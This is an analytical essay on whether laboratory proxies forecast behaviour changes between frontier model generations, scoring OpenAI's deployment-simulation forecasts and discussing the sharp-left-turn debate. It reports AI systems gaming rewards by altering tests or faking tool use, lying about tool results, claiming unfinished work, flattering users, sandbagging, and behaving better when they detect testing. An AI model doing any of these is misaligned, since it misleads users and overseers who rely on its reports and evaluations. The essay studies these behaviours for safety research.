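# Checking laboratory simulations of capability jumps against real changes between frontier model generations

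## What the proxies are and why past model generations can test them

A capability-jump proxy ("proxy" for short) is an experiment on current AI models from which researchers infer how a future, more capable model would behave. They either make a current model more capable or compare weaker models with stronger ones, and record how behaviour differs.

The models in question are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a neural network to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, answer honestly and refuse dangerous requests. This later stage includes alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers and users would want. Some months later the developer releases a stronger model, and must find out whether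 the methods that worked on the old one still work. So far developers have mostly done this by building the new model and checking how it behaves, which is tolerable only while a badly behaved model can do limited damage.

### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

A trained system generalizes when what it learned in training carries over to new situations. Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Almost any task, he argues, teaches a system something about thinking accurately, and the lessons of different tasks are consistent because they all concern the same world. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those its developers intended. So when a system becomes capable enough to master fields far from its training, he expects its competence to carry over without its good behaviour. Soares calls that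 moment a "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but once humans could reason abstractly, they invented condoms to avoid having children.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) restates the argument with a more everyday example. Suppose training leaves a model with a false hunch that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. The hunch will eventually produce code that fails, which gives the model a reason to correct it. A tendency to make users dependent on the model wouldn't cause code to fail, so the model would have no similar reason to correct it.

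Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Millidge's first argument is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Millidge sees a sign of this in the reward model, the component that scores a language model's outputs during training, because it is often a small addition to the main network. The second argument is that people write about their values all the time, so a network that learns from their writing picks up those values with almost no extra training.

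Much of this seems right, but it mostly concerns whether a model can recognize what people want, whereas Soares doubts that the model will act on it. Millidge admits to an incomplete understanding of how training instils values, and allows that a model optimized hard against a reward model may find the reward model's weak spots. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews both camps and attributes part of their disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people check an AI's work at every step, they can restate their wishes whenever a discovery opens up a new option, but an AI that keeps learning by itself will reach options that people's wishes didn't cover. Byrnes finds the evolutionary analogy loose but is still mostly pessimistic.

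On Soares's view, the record of past models can't settle this. He has already said that a model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions is not much evidence either way. He also expects scores on various alignment measures to improve before the sharp left turn and create a false sense of security. A run of well-behaved generations is therefore compatible with his view. Past generations can test the narrower question of whether the experiments researchers use to look ahead have given correct forecasts before.

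### Why researchers need a stand-in

The direct test would be to build the far more capable model, give it the chance to do something catastrophic, and see whether it declines. If it doesn't, there may be no second try, a problem that Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Carlsmith also notes that the more capable model does not exist, so nobody can collect data on it, even data that would be safe to collect.

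More thorough testing of the present model does not close the gap either, because a good score shows only that the model behaves well on the inputs researchers tested. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the same training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.

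Carlsmith suggests studying comparable changes in settings where a failure does no harm, provided that the AI is not hiding how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers already do similar work. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger describes how researchers deliberately build the feared failure into a current model and study the result. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger suspects that the strongest evidence for a training method's safety will eventually have to come from testing it on such models first. He also calls for better predictions of how a training method will generalize. If he is right, safety judgments will depend heavily on proxies, and researchers will need to know how often those proxies have been misleading.

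### Four kinds of proxy

The oldest design compares models of different sizes within a family. A developer trains several models on the same text by the same recipe, varying only the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned) and, with it, the computing power used in training. Researchers might then ask each model the same political questions, after the user mentions being a conservative or a liberal, and count how often the answer sides with the user. If that share rises with model size, they extend the trend to a model larger than any in the family. OpenAI applied the same logic to capability when it built GPT-4, forecasting some aspects of its performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

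A newer design compares a model before and after RL reasoning training. This is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching checkable answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, after long written reasoning. The most useful case is a same-base pair, meaning two models of the same size that are built on the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. DeepSeek's V3 chat model and R1 reasoning model are one example. Researchers can give both models a faulty program with a set of tests and count how often each one alters the tests instead of fixing the program.

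How much else changes depends on how careful the experimenter is. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually well-controlled comparison at OpenAI. They trained two models by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power. The training data were identical for 95% of that compute. For the other 5%, one model received standard material and the other received health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The aim was to improve conduct, not capability, but the same design would work for studying a capability gain. Most before-and-after comparisons are much less controlled, because the reasoning model has usually had more training in total as well as a different kind of training.

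Researchers can also give the same model more reasoning time. They might present the same faulty program twice, letting the model write up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) before it answers the first time and up to 16,000 the second. This is the cleanest comparison of the four because only the computation spent on the answer changes, while the model's parameters stay the same. It is also inexpensive to run. Its limitation is that extra time helps a model make better use of what it has learned but doesn't teach it anything new.

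Fine-tuning on a narrow skill or bad habit, by contrast, keeps the size of the network and all its earlier training fixed and varies only a small set of added examples. Researchers take a finished model and train it a little further on specialized examples, such as computer code with security holes. They might then ask the model about matters unrelated to code to see whether its conduct has shifted there too. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, then put them through general alignment tests. An induced-misalignment model is one deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour so that researchers can study it. The literature often calls this a "model organism", as Hubinger does.

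A bad habit is a proxy only in a loose sense, because it is not a gain in capability. Researchers use it to learn how far a small change in training spreads through the rest of a model's behaviour, which they also need to know about a gain in capability.

### The narrow-gain objection

All of these designs are clear because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. But when developers replace a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, they change the data, the scale and the training methods, and they often give the new model tools the old one lacked, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. So a critic can fairly say that an induced gain is too narrow to tell us anything about a real jump.

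The changes may also interact. For example, larger models might flatter users more, while cleaner training data might make models flatter users less. Two experiments could establish both effects without showing whether a new model that is larger and has cleaner data would flatter users more or less. Similarly, a model without tools that can only write text into a chat window has no test files to alter, so a study of its reasoning in that setting would reveal little about what it would do if it could edit them.

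Hubinger gives a reason to worry about the size of the induced gain too. A language model can play many characters, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones that score well. A weak model plays a superintelligent schemer badly, so training selects against that character, but a much stronger model might play it well, and training could then favour it. An experiment that makes a weak model only slightly stronger, starting from a level where the schemer still scores badly, would miss this effect.

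These are reasons why proxies might fail, but whether they do is an empirical question. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel also leaves out most of the aircraft, and engineers learned which omissions mattered by comparing tunnel readings with the behaviour of real aircraft in flight.

For language models, the equivalent of a flight is a transition, meaning the replacement of one frontier model generation by the next and the resulting change in behaviour. There have been a fair number of transitions by now. Each is a natural experiment, because developers made the change to improve their products and researchers can use it to compare behaviour before and after. Developers also changed everything at once, which is the condition that proxies cannot handle according to the narrow-gain objection.

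Many things change between two model generations, so it is hard to say which change caused a difference in behaviour. This matters less for scoring a forecast. Suppose a researcher inferred from a comparison of model sizes that the next generation would flatter its users more. If it did, her forecast was correct, whatever the cause. She may also have been lucky, so a single correct forecast is weak evidence and a longer record is more informative.

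A more awkward problem is that hardly anyone registered such forecasts before the new models came out. People who already know how things turned out have to reconstruct most of the forecasts from what earlier papers reported, and they may read those papers too generously.

### What to compare across a transition

The quantity of interest is a model's propensity, which is how often it does something when it has the chance, not whether it can. If a model could alter the tests in 100 programming tasks and does so in three, its propensity on those tasks is 3%. The next generation may be far more skilled at altering tests but do it in only one task out of 100. Ordinary capability benchmarks would show the gain in skill but not the drop in propensity.

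Each propensity needs to be scored separately, because models don't seem to improve or worsen on all of them together. When Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a large suite of alignment evaluations on OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is above chance but weak (1 would mean that every evaluation ranked the models in the same order). A proxy's success in forecasting one behaviour is therefore little evidence that it will forecast another.

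For four behaviours, the results of earlier proxy experiments can be checked against later frontier models. Reward hacking, which some papers call specification gaming, is scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend, typically by altering the tests. It can happen during training or in use. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, as when a model praises a business plan with an obvious flaw.

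Inverse scaling is a pattern in which performance or behaviour gets worse as models get larger or use more compute. It interests safety researchers because bigger models usually do better, and because people are tempted to extrapolate a worsening trend.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that researchers are testing it. It is "verbalized" when the model says so in its written reasoning. Unlike reward hacking and sycophancy, it is an ability, though how often a model verbalizes it is a propensity. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, which would make the measured rates of reward hacking and sycophancy too low.

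## Stating a prediction and choosing how to score it

The claim that more capable models will cheat more is too vague to score. A new model might alter more tests in programming tasks but invent fewer sources in essays, and supporters and critics of the claim could both cite those results. A prediction is checkable when researchers specify in advance which observations would count against it.

### Writing the prediction down

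A forecaster first chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it. Reward hacking covers many acts, so she might choose one, such as altering the supplied tests. She would then specify 100 faulty programs, the tools the model may use, and the rule for deciding whether an answer counts as a hack. She also names the transition from one particular model to its successor, and the product in which people use them, such as a chat window or a coding agent with access to files.

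Next she states the direction and size of the change, for example that the rate will rise from 2% to 6%. Predicting only that the rate will rise is a weak forecast, because a coin flip would often be right and a rise to 2.1% would satisfy it as fully as a rise to 40%.

The forecaster should also write down the mechanism she has in mind, perhaps that RL reasoning training rewards a passing test however the model obtained it, because the forecast can come true even if the mechanism is wrong. For example, the new model might alter more tests only because its developer let it edit test files for the first time. She would still be right about the direction, but her experiment would deserve little credit, and nobody should rely on it to predict the next transition.

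The prediction and its scoring rule need a date, ideally one that a third party can confirm. Researchers register them by depositing a dated copy in a public archive before they see the outcome. They can still change either one afterwards, but readers will be able to see the change.

Once the prediction is stated, the method of measurement has to stay the same. The grader is often a language model that applies written instructions to each answer, and new instructions can change the measured rate even if the tested model's behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, provide an example. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put the expected rate of harassment violations at about 56 per 100,000 conversation turns. Eleven weeks later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the rate for GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 8.6.

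OpenAI significantly changed its measuring pipeline between the two estimates, so the apparent improvement of more than sixfold may not reflect a difference between the models. When it ran both models through the new pipeline, it expected about the same amount of disallowed content from each on average. OpenAI also concluded that it could no longer fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

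Finally, the forecaster must choose rival forecasts to compare with her own, because hers is useful only if it improves on what people could have predicted without it. The simplest rival is the persistence baseline, the forecast that the next generation will behave like the last one, which requires no experiment. Another natural rival is whatever safety test the developer already runs.

### Reconstructing predictions from old papers

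Few proxy experiments came with such a document, so anyone checking one years later has to turn its finding into a forecast. This means assuming that what rose with capability in the experiment should also rise in a more capable generation of models. The original researchers may never have made that assumption, so a failed forecast is evidence against using the proxy for prediction, and not necessarily against their paper.

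Hindsight is the larger difficulty. A long paper may report a rising trend on one dataset and a flat one on another, and its discussion section may contain a speculation that happens to fit later events. Whoever reconstructs the prediction must decide which of these to count as the prediction, which later measurement it referred to and which pair of models to compare. Even if they make each choice honestly, the resulting record could make the proxies look more accurate than they are.

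One safeguard is to use the claim in the paper's abstract, because the authors chose it as their main finding before anyone knew how later models would behave. Another is to look for papers that reported the opposite result and score those too. If one group found that flattery rises with model size and another found that it falls, recording only the group that turned out to be right would make the method look perfect when it was right half the time. It also helps to set a rule for choosing the transition, such as the same developer's next flagship model after publication, and to apply it to every paper.

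Even with these precautions, a successful prediction deserves less weight if it was reconstructed afterward than if it was registered in advance. A failed reconstructed prediction is harder to dismiss, unless the person who reconstructed it set out to discredit the proxy. Reconstruction also tends to lose the size of the predicted change, because an abstract that reports a trend seldom gives a rate for a model that doesn't exist yet, so often only the direction can be scored.

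### Scoring direction and size

Suppose the old model altered the tests in 2 of 100 tasks, our forecaster predicted 6 for the new model, and the new model altered them in 3.

Directional accuracy is the share of predictions that correctly said whether a behaviour would rise or fall:

directional accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

She predicted "up", and the rate went up. If she made five such predictions and got three directions right, her directional accuracy is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Whether 60% is good depends on the period. If most behaviours were getting worse, someone who always predicted "up" would also do well, so it helps to compare her score with theirs.

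Multiplicative error is the factor by which a predicted rate missed the observed one, in either direction. With *p* for the predicted rate and *q* for the observed rate,

multiplicative error = the larger of *p*/*q* and *q*/*p*

Her error is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. It would also have been 2 if she had predicted 1.5%. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. Ratios suit rare behaviours, where a rise from 1 to 10 cases in 100,000 is tiny in percentage points but means ten times as many incidents. A count of zero makes the error impossible to calculate, because it requires dividing by zero. The usual fix, Jeffreys smoothing, adds half a case to the count and one to the number of trials, so 0 of 100 becomes 0.5 ÷ 101, or about 0.5%.

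Negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the observed count would be to someone who believed the forecast. Averaged over the number of answers, it is

NLL = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and lower scores are better. For our forecaster this gives −[0.03 ln 0.06 + 0.97 ln 0.94], or about 0.144. A forecast of exactly 3% would have scored 0.135, the best possible result here. The attraction of this rule is that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the rate she really believes. It also allows statistical tests, for which multiplicative error is poorly suited.

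But this score gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones, regardless of severity. It penalises a twofold error about a hundred times as much for a behaviour that occurs in 100 of 100,000 answers as for one that occurs in a single answer.

The persistence baseline has the simplest formula:

predicted new rate = observed old rate

In the example, the no-change baseline predicts 2%. Its multiplicative error is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and its negative log-likelihood is about 0.137, so it beats our forecaster on both scores. She correctly predicted a rise, but overshot so far that ignoring her experiment would have given a better estimate. The baseline has no score for direction because it never predicts a change.

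### How OpenAI forecast its own models

OpenAI appears to have the fullest public record of forecasts scored this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it.

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking grades these replies using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

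The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, giving three transitions. The sample, and therefore the forecasts, covers only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes business accounts, coding products and conversations with attached files.

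For the transitions to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they ran the method retrospectively, when the real rates already existed. For GPT-5.4 they registered three hypotheses in advance:

- Simulation would be more accurate than the persistence baseline.
- Simulation would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its system cards.
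- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more.

Challenging Prompts contains deliberately hard cases, so failure rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use. To forecast real rates from it, the researchers fitted a line for each category to data from the three earlier models, relating the test score to the real rate on a logarithmic scale. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this competing method was probably less accurate than it could have been.

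### Large changes: 12 of 13 directions correct

When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13. These cases cover the nine categories for which both methods produce a forecast. With smaller changes included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27.

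Twelve of 13 is impressive, though less so given that the researchers could pick out the large changes only after seeing the real rates. The figure therefore measures how often simulation was right when a large change occurred. Someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know how often a predicted change turns out to be real. Nine of the 13 cases also come from the retrospective part. A forum announcement of the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92% as a result of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the cases, all of which simulation got right, belong to GPT-5.4.

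Challenging Prompts was also easy to beat. Eight of the 13 changes were increases, so always predicting an increase would have scored higher. Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change, which counts as a wrong answer. The real rates were also very low. GPT-5.2's observed rate of 0.8 per 100,000 amounts to one or two flagged replies in a sample of 200,000.

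Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of each change by comparing two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new. A flaw that lowers both rates by the same factor therefore doesn't change the predicted direction. I would read the 12 of 13 result differently if they had compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate. For harassment in the transition to GPT-5.1, the simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The predicted direction was right, but the simulated rate for the new model was only about half the real one.

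### Rates: no better than persistence overall

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Predicted and observed rates were also strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale (0.91 out of a possible 1). The correlation is less informative than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and a persistence forecast, which assumes rates stay the same, would reflect those differences too.

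The registered test found no sign that simulation had an advantage over persistence itself. Simulation had the lower negative log-likelihood in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average was slightly worse. The researchers recalculated the average difference between the methods for every possible combination of swapping their scores within categories. About 66% of the combinations favoured simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.6567).

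A handful of categories explain most of this. The rates below are per 100,000 replies, and the errors are multiplicative.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed (the persistence forecast) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of simulation | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
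| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Simulation did very well on lying about tools (misstating what a tool returned or inventing results). The real rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. But on negative log-likelihood, simulation's poor forecast for inventing facts worsened its score slightly more than this success improved it, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the overall deficit. The better forecast for extremism made almost no difference because extremism is so rare. Two or three categories decided the outcome, so we can't conclude from this test that persistence is the better method either.

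Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For those rates, persistence is nearly right by definition, while any constant bias in the simulation adds error. Measured by multiplicative error, simulation beat persistence in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because she won't know beforehand how much a behaviour's rate will change.

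Simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, with a lower negative log-likelihood in 6 of 9 categories and a lower average (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. A family of models of different sizes would not have shown this behavior unless the same bug had affected their training.

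Simulation would have revealed the new habit. When the researchers later replayed old GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour found it, even though GPT-5 lacked it. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, found in retrospect, of a fairly common behaviour. The third hypothesis also held, because the researchers found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

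Knowing about a behaviour did not make its rate easy to forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0, so the forecast suggested a steep fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

To find the cause of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Because the same model and conversations had produced the real rate, any remaining gap had to come from the replay itself, and most of the error did. They suspect that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users were asking mattered less in the worst cases, although rates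 also drift within the lifetime of a single model.

Tools are also hard to replay because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and websites as they were that day, and it would be reckless to let an untested model act on live systems. So the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

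Later figures suggest the replay has improved. In July 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison could be scored as a forecast if OpenAI publishes the matching rates from real use.

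### A version for outsiders

People outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

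That is better than one would expect from conversations two or three years old. A companion study with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. But the accuracy of the forecasts varied widely, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Errors were also about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed work. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools, so a model has few opportunities to misbehave in these ways.

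Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a grader found anything wrong with a reply. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.973). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chat may reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or both scores may mainly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They can't tell which is correct, and until someone can, a forecaster interested in one particular behaviour should avoid such overall scores.

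### A standard of comparison for the proxies

The researchers made all their GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real rates, but they finalized some of them after the model's release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the predictions pre-registered and does not mention the update.

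Updating the forecasts in April changed how simulation compared with the other methods. With the March forecasts, simulation did not clearly beat persistence (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). With the April forecasts, it clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006) but still not persistence (p = 0.20). The update also changed individual forecasts, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) implied 46.6 harassment violations per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5, further from the observed 63.4, assuming OpenAI counted violations the same way both times.

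After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made persistence look worse than it was, so correcting it made their own method compare less favorably. They published all three sets of results, so readers can see how much the verdict depends on the version. I see no reason to suspect they tuned the update to fit the outcome, but anyone who wants forecasts made strictly before release has to use the March ones, which are the weaker set.

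The more basic limit is that Deployment Simulation can start only once the new model exists. It then predicts how that model will behave in conversations like last month's. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, such as a new set of tools. The method also can't detect very rare failures, since OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

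Deployment Simulation gives us a standard for judging proxies, although it isn't one itself. Its forecasters had the finished model, real conversations and a fixed grader, and they still could not beat persistence on rates overall. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand accurate rates from someone who had only a smaller or older model. A fairer test of a proxy is whether it correctly predicts the direction of large changes. If it is also used to predict a rate, that prediction has to be more accurate than persistence.

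Six entries are enough to record any of these predictions and compare it with others. The same entries serve for predictions about reward hacking, sycophancy, inverse scaling and evaluation awareness, even though most of those are reconstructed and many will have no figure for size. Under "mechanism" goes the cause that the forecasters proposed and whether later evidence supports it. The calculator-hacking forecast for GPT-5.4 would look like this:

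| Entry | Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The behaviour will occur in 1.7 of 100,000 ChatGPT replies |
| Date | 20 April 2026, after release but before the researchers saw the real rate |
| Registered or reconstructed | Registered |
| Direction | Wrong: the forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, and the real rate rose to 35.2 |
| Size | Too low by a factor of 21 |
| Mechanism | None proposed |

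## Measuring what really changed between two generations

Scoring a forecast requires a reliable measurement of what happened afterwards. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records of real conversations, so they usually have to give the old and new models a test and compare the results. The results may differ because the models differ or because the researcher tested them differently, and it takes some care to tell which.

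### Testing both models in the same way

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new model alters tests more often than its predecessor. She gives both models the same faulty programs, with the same instructions, file access and limit on reasoning. A single grader then applies the same written rule to every answer, without knowing which model produced it.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) came close to this arrangement. It tested 24 models on the same 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, a user who claims startup experience presses the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the models from 1 to 5 on each scenario, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. GPT-4o passed 64.0% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed 87.1%.

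The old model also has to still be available. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, revised its test suite in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed extensive changes to the software that connects them to tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR did run the new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 before OpenAI retired them.

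Anyone who plans to score a forecast should therefore test the old model before its successor replaces it, and keep the complete answers. A researcher who later changes the grader can then run the new one on the stored answers. Williams and colleagues recomputed some of GPT-5's scores because OpenAI's graders had changed since GPT-5's system card. But stored answers don't help if the tasks change. Models with public parameters are easier to study, since anyone can keep a copy.

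The number of attempts matters too. In the earlier example, the rate of altered tests rose from 2 to 3 in 100, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 3,800 independent attempts by each model. Running 100 programs 38 times each is less informative, because a model tends to treat the same task in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and its error estimates allow for the choice of families and tasks as well as for luck in each run (METR, 2026).

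### Changes that come from the test

A fixed grader can still distort a comparison. Suppose the true rate of a fault falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the grader also wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The measured rates will be about 2% and 1.5%, so the fault will seem to have fallen by a quarter when it actually fell by half.

Petrova and Burden checked their grader against people by having five participants rate each of 50 conversations. The grader's scores correlated well with the average human scores (0.84), but the grader and the participants seldom picked the same specific faults (an overlap of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). We can therefore trust the overall pass rates more than the count of any single fault, although forecasters usually want that count. A human check should also cover answers from both models, because the newer one may misbehave in ways that the grader is more likely to miss.

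Saturation, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum, can hide a real change. Petrova and Burden found it in their scenarios on harmful content and on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They can't say whether current models handle these situations well or the scenarios are too easy. Either way, two equal scores near the maximum are poor evidence that behaviour stayed the same. The problem recurs because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

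Different testing software can also produce a false change. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect, it compared several models on both using the same tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's o3 could complete half the time fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Sonnet 4.5's figure was therefore 1.3 times o3's on Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's on Inspect. The uncertainty in each figure is large, and METR saw only very small differences between the two systems when it ran three models on its newer tasks. But it did find that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria.

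METR picks tools to suit each model when it measures capability, because it wants to see the best the model can do. A comparison of propensities should instead give both models identical tools, since tools determine what a model has the chance to do. If the forecast concerns a product, the researcher can run a second comparison in which each model has the tools its users get. A rise that appears only in the second comparison probably comes from the new tools. The researcher should also try several wordings of the instructions, because METR believes that wording and prompts affect how often models cheat.

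### How large was the jump?

A proxy links behaviour to a gain in capability, so checking it requires knowing how much capability the real transition added. If a paper found that flattery rises with model size, comparing an old model with a new one that is barely more capable is a weak test of the finding.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the underlying statistics, which come from educational testing. They estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a gain of ten points should represent the same progress anywhere on it. These are Epoch AI's scores for some of OpenAI's models:

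| Transition | ECI before | ECI after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 128.8 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 142.7 | 150.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 150.0 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 149.6 | 153.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 153.3 | 156.5 | 3.2 |

The last three rows are the transitions in OpenAI's forecasting study. Each added far less capability than the arrival of reasoning models did, so even perfect forecasts of them would be weak evidence about forecasting across a large jump. New behaviour evidently doesn't require a jump in capability, since calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which was no more capable than GPT-5 on this index.

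Small gaps on the index mean little. The 90% interval for GPT-4o runs from 124.2 to 130.7. Epoch AI also re-estimates all the scores together whenever new results come in, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 161.0 in a table from earlier in 2026 and 162.5 in a later one. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would inflate a model's score.

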